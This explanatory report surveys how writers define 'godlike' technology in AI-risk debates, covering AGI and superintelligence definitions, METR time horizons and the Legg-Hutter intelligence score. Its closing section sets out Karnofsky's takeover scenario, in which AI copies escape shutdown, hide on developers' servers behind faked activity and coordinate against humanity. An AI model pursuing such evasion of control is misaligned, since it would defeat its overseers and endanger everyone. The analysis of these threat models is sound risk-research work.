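# What counts as godlike technology in debates about AI risk

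## Where the phrase comes from and what it refers to

"Godlike technology" is a loose name for technology whose power resembles the power people ascribe to gods. Writers do not agree on how powerful a technology must be to qualify. Some apply the phrase to tools that humanity already has, some to artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody has yet built, and some would reserve it for engineering on the scale of a star. This causes confusion in debates about AI risk, where someone who warns that companies are building something godlike and someone who replies that nothing godlike is in sight may be thinking of different machines.

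### Two uses of the phrase

On 9 September 2009, the biologist Edward O. Wilson spoke at Harvard alongside James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, the moderator, Robert Krulwich, asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson answered yes, "if we are honest and smart", but said the obstacle was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". He called the combination terrifically dangerous and thought it was nearing a point of crisis.

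Wilson said "have" because he was talking about technology that already existed in 2009, and he named no particular machine. A lecture he gave seven months later makes his meaning clearer. Harvard Gazette's *‘Settle down,’ warns E.O. Wilson* (2010) paraphrases him as describing humanity as wielding "godlike power over the natural world". His evidence was an extinction rate 1,000 times the natural background rate. He listed causes such as habitat destruction, overharvesting and pollution, which ordinary technology like ploughs, trawlers and power stations can produce.

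Wilson repeated the formula in several versions, and in each the technology looks godlike compared with the people who hold it. His 2012 book *The Social Conquest of Earth* describes "a Star Wars civilization, with Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technology", a line that Milan (2013), in *Star Wars civilization*, traces to page 7. While promoting the book, he told Hymas (2014), in *A Star Wars civilization with Stone Age emotions*, that the technology was "dragging us forward in ways that are totally unpredictable". Some years later, in *What Is Human Nature?*, a video about human creativity, he gave banks and religions as examples of medieval institutions and called modern humanity a "chimera of evolution", a creature made of parts from different ages.

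Ian Hogarth, who invests in AI start-ups and co-writes the annual *State of AI* report, set a different threshold. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* that urged companies to slow the race toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do what people can do). He wrote that "a three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent", in a passage that Al-Sibai quotes at length in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*. He preferred "God-like AI", by which he meant a "superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously", understands its environment without supervision and "can transform the world around it". He added that "we are not here yet". In another line, which Longreads picked out, he wrote that such a system could be "a force beyond our control or understanding".

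Hogarth chose the new name to convey magnitude, but he gives no way to measure it. The new name also sets a higher bar than AGI, though he doesn't say so. Earlier in the essay he describes AGI as a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. A machine could do that and be no cleverer than a good human scientist, whereas his God-like AI is "superintelligent" by definition. He later writes that much of the debate is about whether AGI, if it comes, will be God-like or merely "human level", which makes sense only if AGI and God-like AI are different things. The essay also contains a third, much lower bar. Hogarth quotes the Go champion Ke Jie, who said after losing to DeepMind's program in 2017 that it had become "like a god of Go", a comparison based on skill at a single board game.

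What counts as godlike also depends on which gods a speaker has in mind. 72news.ru's *Фантасты объяснили разницу в страхах перед ИИ в Китае и на Западе* (2026), a Russian summary of a *New Scientist* piece by Annalee Newitz, reports a conversation with the Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan. Newitz sees the Christian picture of one all-powerful God in Western talk of superintelligence. Chen replied that Chinese tradition has no such figure, and that its deities are more like powerful neighbours with official duties. This is a novelist's generalisation, reported second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese people think about AI. Whatever they think, a machine might match a minor god responsible for rain long before it matched the God of the Bible, and on the strictest reading of "godlike" nothing will ever qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026),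 a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, states that even an AI far beyond human level would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it.

### Power in human hands, and power in the machine's

Wilson and Hogarth differ about who holds the power, as well as about how powerful a technology must be to count as godlike. In Wilson's formula, people own the technology, and the danger comes from their emotions and institutions, which are too old for it. The physicist Freeman Dyson spoke of nuclear weapons in a similar way in a 1981 documentary that Hogarth quotes, saying they give people "an illusion of illimitable power". Used strictly, "godlike technology" means tools like these, which give people enormous power. Hogarth's "God-like AI" is a machine that would hold the power itself.

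The precautions needed depend on whether people or a machine holds the power. If people hold it, it makes sense to work on their laws, treaties and self-restraint. If a machine holds it, good laws help only to the extent that someone can still make the machine comply or stop anyone from building it.

A superintelligent machine that obeys only a few people is an awkward in-between case. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, on what would happen if AI companies did manage to control their most powerful systems. He says the result would be "the most intense concentration of power in human history", with superintelligent machines that obey a tiny handful of people. Such a machine could be exactly as capable as one that obeys nobody. The difference is whether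 some person can give it orders and stop it. As long as someone can, it counts as godlike technology, though that may not reassure people outside the group.

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covers a 2026 post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that humanity could lose control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives all humans more agency. In effect, he fears a machine having this power but wants humans to have it. Wang believes this is possible, but probably only if the whole industry changes course.

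### Four terms

An **AI agent** is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. If someone asks an agent to fix a faulty program, it opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

**AGI** is AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary widely. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has collected several. One from 1997 required systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could work in essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of five levels, and ChatGPT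 already qualified for the lowest, "Emerging" AGI. Genewein and colleagues mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a much higher bar, describing AGI as the ten most knowledgeable and competent people you know of combined into one tireless worker who speaks 100 languages and is paid less than the minimum wage.

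**Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though more formal definitions differ on whether the comparison is with individuals, large organisations or all of humanity combined. The word now also has an official sense in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's stated reason, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that the growing capabilities of today's leading systems "increasingly represent" a new era of Super Intelligence. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains, so it includes quite ordinary software. The order also gives Trump's science and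 technology assistant 60 days to propose a statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. When Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams had to tell its readers that he did not mean the president's term. Most people who argue about AI risk don't mean it either, and the rest of this report uses "superintelligence" in its older sense.

A **Dyson swarm** is a vast number of collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its energy output. It is named after Freeman Dyson, and "Dyson sphere" is the looser and more popular term.

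### A ladder for comparing thresholds

It helps to compare the many thresholds for "godlike" technology against a single list of examples. This list, the capability ladder, has six steps.

1. **An assistant that answers questions.** A person asks, the system replies, and the person does everything else.
2. **An agent that completes tasks of many hours.** Among the recent feats that Genewein and colleagues mention is the transfer of a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.
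3. **AI that matches experts in nearly all cognitive work.** OpenAI's charter definition of AGI belongs near here. The median-person definition belongs lower down.
4. **AI that exceeds humanity as a whole, or could overpower it.** Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together.
5. **Self-replicating industry and molecular manufacturing.** The first means factories and robots that build more factories and robots without human labour. The second means machinery that assembles products molecule by molecule.
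6. **A civilisation that captures a star's output.** A Dyson swarm is the standard example.

Wilson's technology is hard to place on this ladder because most of it involves no AI. A civilisation could meet his standard without reaching step 1. Hogarth's God-like AI sits at step 4, though the phrase about transforming the world hints at step 5.

The ladder is meant for comparison, not as a forecast, and its steps may not arrive in order. Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to have uneven abilities and point out that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. A system that was brilliant at breaking into computers but mediocre at law might therefore be able to overpower people (step 4) before it matched experts in all fields (step 3). Human engineers might get self-replicating factories working with quite modest software. Reaching step 4 also would not guarantee the steps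 above it. Genewein and colleagues list Dyson spheres and nanobots that reshape matter at will among the things a superintelligence might not achieve.

The ladder also mixes two kinds of thing. Steps 1 to 3 describe what a mind can do, while steps 5 and 6 describe what an economy can build, which takes ore, energy and time as well as ideas. Step 4 combines the two, because exceeding humanity in thought depends only on the machine's abilities, but overpowering humanity also depends on what the machine can get hold of and how well people defend themselves. How quickly a more intelligent machine could lead to new construction is an open question. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* invites readers to imagine all the ideas and technologies of the century from 1925 to 2025 packed into a single decade. That century produced the computer and the discovery of DNA's structure,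 but it did not bring humanity to step 5.

A last difficulty is that Steps 3 and 4 compare AI with people, who become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues describe an absurd extreme in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building a superintelligence and having it do the work. They avoid the problem by measuring AGI against what today's median person can do. Anyone who calls a technology godlike similarly needs to say whom they are comparing it with, since a medieval farmer and a present-day state would judge a nuclear submarine very differently.

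Four views about how to use the word "godlike" have serious defenders. Some people think humanity's existing tools already qualify, or at least that today's AI agents do. Others reserve the word for AI that could outperform or overpower humanity as a whole. A third group reserves it for engineering on at least the scale of planets and stars. Some critics would drop the word because they think it misleads people about AI however it is defined.

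## The view that existing tools and today's AI agents already qualify

Humanity crossed the lowest threshold for "godlike" technology long ago. The argument is that few gods were all-powerful. The Greeks built temples to Zeus, who threw thunderbolts, and to Hermes, who flew about carrying messages. Today an ordinary passenger can cross the Atlantic in an afternoon and phone home with barely any delay, and one nuclear weapon does far more damage than a thunderbolt. If such powers were enough for a god, then machines that give them to people are godlike, and the word sounds excessive only because we are used to the machines.

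"Godlike" only means like a god in some respect, so a technology can qualify even if critics point out that Zeus, unlike the technology, was immortal and needed no raw materials. A stronger objection to this low bar is that its defenders seldom say which respects matter, or how many a technology must match.

### Clarke's law and Brand's catalogue

Two texts from 1968 express the idea behind this view. One is the third law of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws*, he first published it in a letter to *Science* that January, then in a footnote to the 1973 revision of his book *Profiles of the Future*. The idea was older than Clarke, as University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* points out, and earlier science fiction had led up to it.

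In *Any Sufficiently Advanced Intelligence*, Cannon (2023) derives a corollary from Clarke's law about magic, that any sufficiently advanced intelligence is indistinguishable from God. He means a God who works within natural law, an idea he finds in Mormon theology. He also warns that greater intelligence does not entail greater goodness.

Neither version can set a threshold. "Sufficiently" leaves the required level open, so no technology could ever count against Clarke's law. Whether a technology is "indistinguishable" from magic depends on the onlooker's knowledge as well as the machine. A conjuror's card trick can meet this standard with the right audience, while a radio doesn't meet it with an engineer. The law explains why an old technology can look ordinary to us and miraculous to our ancestors, but someone worried about danger needs to know what the technology can do.

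The other text is closer to a claim about power. Stewart Brand opened his *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to useful tools, with the sentence "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." In the passage that follows, which Reason's *We Are as Gods and Might as Well Get Good at It* quotes, he contrasts the "remotely done power and glory" of governments, big business, schools and churches with a new "intimate, personal power", meaning the power of individuals to educate themselves and shape their own surroundings. Godlike power in this sense requires very little hardware. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the catalogue's readers wanted to know where to buy a windmill, how to keep bees and where to find a computer.

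Smithsonian Magazine also reads Brand's sentence as a call for a new environmentalism, from someone who saw that people were already altering the conditions for life on Earth. On that reading, the power belongs to humanity as a whole, which is close to what Wilson meant. Elkington (2009) reports in *Stewart Brand Was God* that Brand had changed the motto to "We are as gods and HAVE to get good at it."

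### What AI agents can now do

People who apply the low bar to AI can point to several recent feats, including one by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. METR evaluated an early version in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*).

A time horizon is a length of task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a human expert would need. At the 50% horizon, METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The method, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, has three steps:

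1. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and records how often it succeeds.
2. People do the same tasks, which gives each task a human completion time, *t*.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of *t*. Such a curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where *a* and *b* are fitted numbers. P is one half when a = b log t, and the *t* that satisfies this equation is the 50% horizon.

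The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter, because agents succeed more often on short tasks. Mythos's 16-hour figure means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 16 hours, or about two working days. The model itself may take much less time, or more.

The upper end of this estimate is uncertain because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) expanded in January took people eight hours or longer. Human completion times are also noisy. In March, METR (2026) thought that correcting for this might lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. Even a 60% reduction would leave Mythos with a 50% horizon of more than six hours.

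Another feat is GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. OpenAI, which launched the model on 3 September 2026, reports a score of 98%, and Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) repeats the figure. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 as about 5%. Between the two results, Epoch corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but mistakes in the problems can't explain most of a gap that wide.

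The program translation at step 2 of the capability ladder is another example. It covered the 535,496 lines of Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript programmers, in 11 days.

Astra's most risk-relevant achievement is in computer security. OpenAI says that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's browser that runs JavaScript, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI has classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it restricts the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. Both the finding and the classification come from OpenAI itself, but a company has commercial reasons not to declare its product too dangerous for most of its customers, so the classification is more credible than a boast about benchmark scores would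 be.

If impressive feats were enough to make something godlike, too many things would qualify. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that if superintelligence just means exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator qualifies because nobody can match it at arithmetic. Dogs would also qualify because they are better than people at catching drug smugglers. Anyone defending such a low bar therefore needs a reason to count an AI agent but not a calculator.

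Breadth may be one thing that sets today's AI agents apart from ordinary tools. The novelist Robin Sloan, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, argues that AGI has already arrived because "generality has been achieved". Earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo, which played Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, were each trained for one purpose. Language models were also trained for a purpose, but they turned out to be useful for a vast range of others. Sloan is defending the word "AGI", and breadth is only part of what "godlike" requires, since a system can be broad but weak. Still, breadth and the computer-security results together distinguish today's agents from a calculator fairly well.

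### Why machine feats stop seeming remarkable

Few people feel that they live among gods. Defenders of the low bar attribute this to habituation, meaning that people stop noticing what they see every day. Hans Ulrich Obrist's interview with Brand is headlined "We haven't noticed that we are as gods". With AI the effect is more specific. When a machine acquires a skill that people took as a mark of intelligence, they stop treating it as one.

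Writers usually sum this up as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler says in his CV that he was misquoted and that his wording, from about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) helped spread the saying.

The popular version is about a research field that gets no credit for its successes, whereas Tesler was talking about human self-regard. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. The popular version leaves out animals.

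Some of this pattern is surely bias, as Tesler's explanation suggests, but there is also a good reason to revise a test after a machine passes it. Chess once seemed a good sign of intelligence because people who played it well tended to be good at other hard thinking. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of moves, and it could do nothing else. Observers learned that chess was a poor test because it doesn't require general intelligence, so it made sense to replace it.

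One way to tell revision from bias is to ask whether the critic can name what the machine still lacks, and whether that gap matters for any reason besides excluding the machine. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, is a useful case because he set out his standard in advance. He defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he built puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions. Astra has now scored 99.9% on it, or 62.7% on the standard setup. The foundation that runs the test says this is not proof of AGI because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. That gap is real, and it matters to anyone who wants to use an agent for work. The foundation's argument would be even more convincing if it said in advance what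 passing its next test would prove.

People can reasonably treat a feat as weaker evidence of intelligence once they understand how it was done, but understanding it doesn't make it less *powerful*. Deep Blue's method of winning was a reason to doubt its intelligence, but Kasparov still lost. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers by trying thousands of routine attacks in turn, the hospital has still lost its records. Since "godlike" describes power, this objection weakens the case for a low bar less than it weakens most claims about machine intelligence.

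### Gods that fail half the time

A more damaging objection is that these agents fail too often to be called godlike. A 50% time horizon is the length of task at which an agent is as likely to fail as to succeed. Astra also scores much lower on everyday work than in mathematics. Business Standard reports scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

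Ability also varies widely between kinds of work. The horizons above come mostly from software tasks. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision is poor. For making coffee in the real world, it puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an older model, at about two minutes. *Agi (disambiguation)*, a 2025 essay on jasmi.news, calls AI "neither vaporware nor a demigod" and notes that it discovered new proteins before it could count the r's in "strawberry".

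This unevenness helps explain why AI models can perform spectacular feats yet have modest economic effects. Businesses usually need a whole process done reliably, such as paying every invoice correctly. If a model completes 41.4% of test workflows, someone still has to find and fix the rest, and if checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, the company saves little.

The best reply is that unreliability holds back useful applications more than it holds back some harmful ones. An accountant has to get every line right, but an attacker who can keep trying, and can easily tell when an attempt has worked, needs to succeed only once. If an agent has an even chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Real attempts are less independent than that, because a model that lacks some skill will fail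 for the same reason every time.

Economic effects are a doubtful measure of power. Nuclear weapons have added little to economic output, yet they are clearly powerful. New technologies also take time to spread, and the jasmi.news essay notes that even electricity took decades. But if defenders can always say that the effects will come later, no evidence could prove them wrong. Weak economic effects today are evidence against the claim that agents have transformed society, but only slight evidence against the claim that they can do serious damage.

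### GPT-6 Astra and two bars for AGI

The launch of Astra set off a similar public dispute over a related term, "AGI". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days earlier.

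Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión reported that he gave no definition or further evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such announcements confuse the debate, and that Astra doesn't meet conventional definitions of AGI despite its progress in areas such as programming. He argued that good results on particular benchmarks don't show that a system has the general abilities expected of a human-like intelligence.

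The two sides agree on much of what Astra can do but disagree about what counts as AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested", though his foundation denies that its test proves AGI. If AGI means a system that can do many kinds of work without retraining, as Sloan's argument suggests, Astra easily qualifies, as did several earlier models. OpenAI's own charter sets a much higher standard, under which AI must beat humans at *most* valuable work. The workflow and office scores give little reason to think Astra meets that standard, but they don't rule it out, because a 41.4% score is worse than human performance only if people would score higher.

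The jasmi.news essay had predicted roughly this situation, in which some company would declare AGI, perhaps after doing well on a set of benchmarks, everyone would argue about whether it counted, and the outside world would look "basically the same as the day before". Astra's cybersecurity rating is still a reason for concern, because OpenAI's worry about break-ins applies whether or not the model counts as AGI.

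### Already dangerous, or already survived

If the low bar is right and godlike technology is already here, some people will conclude that the danger is here too. Wilson held this view, and Brand moved some way towards it when he changed "might as well" to "have to". On this view, there is no point in waiting for a superintelligence before strengthening institutions, because people already hold more power than they can manage.

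Others can use the same premise to argue for less worry. Humanity has had aircraft for over a century and nuclear weapons since 1945, and it has survived. If those technologies were godlike, then people can live with godlike power, and a warning that AI companies are building more of it is much less persuasive.

Humanity's survival since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1% chance of global catastrophe every year since then, the chance of getting through all 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. Survival is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable. There is also a selection effect, because only people in a civilisation that has survived can examine its record.

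The alarmed conclusion also has a gap, because a godlike technology isn't necessarily dangerous. Flight is as godlike as anything on the list, and airliners are very safe. The danger depends on how much harm a single misuse can do, how many people are able to commit it, and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. A nuclear weapon can do terrible harm, but few governments own one. A capable hacking agent does less harm per use but could reach far more users, which is presumably why OpenAI restricts access to Astra's hacking abilities. People still control both technologies, so humanity's record with such tools is little evidence of what would happen if a machine held that power independently.

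## The view that the bar is AI able to outperform or overpower humanity

Many people who worry about AI reserve the word "godlike" for AI at step 4 of the capability ladder, which could outthink or defeat humanity as a whole. They would not apply it to today's agents. This view treats three different standards as one. An AI might outperform people at thinking, overpower them in a conflict, or transform their society. Hogarth's description of God-like AI includes all three, since he calls it superintelligent, possibly beyond human control, and able to transform the world.

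An AI could meet one of these standards without the others. An AI on a single disconnected computer might outperform every scientist alive without being able to overpower anyone. A large enough number of ordinary AIs might overpower people even if none was smarter than a competent engineer. A technology can also transform society without being intelligent, as electricity did.

### Outperforming people

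The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from before 2000, he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes calculators and chess programs, which outperform humans only at narrow tasks.

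Defenders of this bar can point to humanity's position among animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide whether the chimpanzees' forests survive, largely because people are more intelligent. An AI that surpassed human intelligence by as wide a margin might have similar power over human affairs, and "godlike" would be a fair description of it.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises.

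A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. If it ran 10,000 times faster, it would do about 27 years of thinking in a day, and the outside world would seem almost frozen to it. Bostrom thinks such speeds are possible because electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons, though fast components don't guarantee fast thinking.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best at tasks that divide into parts, and it improves with more minds or better organisation. Machines have an advantage here, as Bostrom argued in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), because each new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew, whereas a human recruit first needs about twenty years of upbringing.

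A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, however many of them try. A dog couldn't learn algebra even with more time or more dogs to help it, and some problems may be beyond humans in the same way.

The forms suit different tasks. In the reading-group guide's example, a person who ran ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom still expects that each form could eventually build the others. A collective of ordinary minds could do the research that produces a faster or better mind, so in the long run all three could achieve the same things.

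Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar than Bostrom's comparison with the best individual brains. They require artificial superintelligence (ASI) to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, using the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. The fixed date keeps the bar from rising as people get better tools.

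They considered an even higher bar, at which adding a large group of humans to the system would make virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it, partly because it wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if humans had no thinking left to contribute, someone would still have to ask the machine for things humans find worthwhile.

### A score for general intelligence

Bostrom's definition doesn't tell anyone how to compare two minds that are good at different things. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to do this, and the 2026 report, which both of them helped to write, uses their score as its theoretical background. They began with ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned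 the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, done and earned so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. It is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The rewards define the goal, so an environment includes a task.
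- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
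- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with a simple game. Someone tosses two coins, and an agent that correctly guesses the number of heads wins both. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The full score counts every such game, along with every other task that a program can describe.

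The weights favour generalists. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one adds about 0.001 to its score. A generalist that earns half the reward in both adds about 0.063, over sixty times as much. For this reason Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score lower than a very basic program that can learn a little in almost any setting.

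They justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but hardly anyone would choose it. An agent that bets on simple patterns should therefore do well on average, which raises its score.

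The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment in E consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine can reach that score, because AIXI needs K, the length of an environment's shortest description, and no program can calculate K in general. Finding the shortest description would require trying all the shorter programs, but some of these run forever and no general method can identify which ones. Even if someone supplied the values of K, AIXI would still have to weigh all possible futures in all possible environments, which is infeasible in practice. Real machines can only approach the highest score, and Genewein and colleagues add that the brute-force methods for doing so need very rapidly growing computing power to make steady progress.

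Even AIXI would not be all-knowing. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger repeatedly offers a player a $10 note and hands it over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who accepts that one. A perfect reasoner with no warning would die, while someone who missed the pattern might survive.

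A machine could beat people on Legg and Hutter's score without being a threat to them, because the score has two weaknesses as a measure of godlike power. First, it follows Occam's razor in giving complex environments, such as wars, markets and hospitals, tiny weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Second, Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a human would score, and suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind.

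The other weakness is that it is hard to build a usable test from the score. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates approach the true value only in the limit of unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This defends the score well as a definition, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a particular AI has reached a given threshold.

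### Overpowering humanity

Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the risks of AI, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside whether AIs would ever want to do this, and asks what would happen if they tried. His argument goes as follows:

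1. Suppose a company builds an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations to train it and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy.
3. The computing that trained the system could therefore run it for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each.
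4. This would equal about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, and their number could rise into the billions.
5. If so many skilled workers coordinated against humanity, they could probably find servers that people couldn't shut down, recruit human allies, and develop or seize enough weapons to win.

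The figures in steps 2 and 3 depend heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same hardware could run only about three million, too few to rival the human population at the outset. Step 5 is the weakest part, because the AIs would have to escape shutdown early on, when their servers are few and easy to find. Karnofsky calls his account of how they might do this "necessarily speculative", but the argument doesn't depend on any one method. AIs might hide on their developers' own servers behind faked activity, or pay people to rent property for them, and defenders would have to block every method that worked.

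Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a similar bar in *AI Survival Stories*. Their argument has two premises, that AI systems will become "extremely powerful" and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They use "extremely powerful" to mean having the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Like Karnofsky, they think large numbers of AIs might be enough, and they coin "supernumerosity" for a future in which people put millions of human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems.

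Their bar is about what AI *could* do, so the second premise isn't true by definition. The philosophers describe four ways humanity might survive. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, because the science proves too hard or humanity bans the research. In the other two, it does become that powerful, but either its goals don't lead it to destroy people, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. In either of the last two cases, a machine might have godlike power and do no harm.

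The case for this bar is that it matches what people fear. Karnofsky points out that very few things could end human civilisation even if they "tried". An AI that reached this bar would be one of them, however it scored on an intelligence test.

But whether an AI meets this bar depends on humanity's defences. Suppose an AI could win only by breaking into the control systems of several armies. If the armies repaired the flaws it relied on, the AI would fall below the bar without having changed. Conversely, if governments handed more of their weapons and power grids to automated systems, an AI that had posed no such threat could reach the bar without improving. Spare computing power also matters. Karnofsky thinks even a single AI could be dangerous in a world with weak computer security and plenty of servers for hire, since it could copy itself and build up its numbers.

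The most natural objection is that defenders will have AI too. If many companies and governments own powerful systems, each should be able to hold off the others. Karnofsky correctly replies that this doesn't help if AIs everywhere share goals that conflict with humanity's and are willing to coordinate, because the systems meant for defence would join the attack. But if some AIs stay loyal, or if their goals differ too much for them to cooperate, the balance of power should work roughly as it does between human rivals. The objection therefore depends on whether AIs from different developers would take the same side, which can't be settled by testing a single model.

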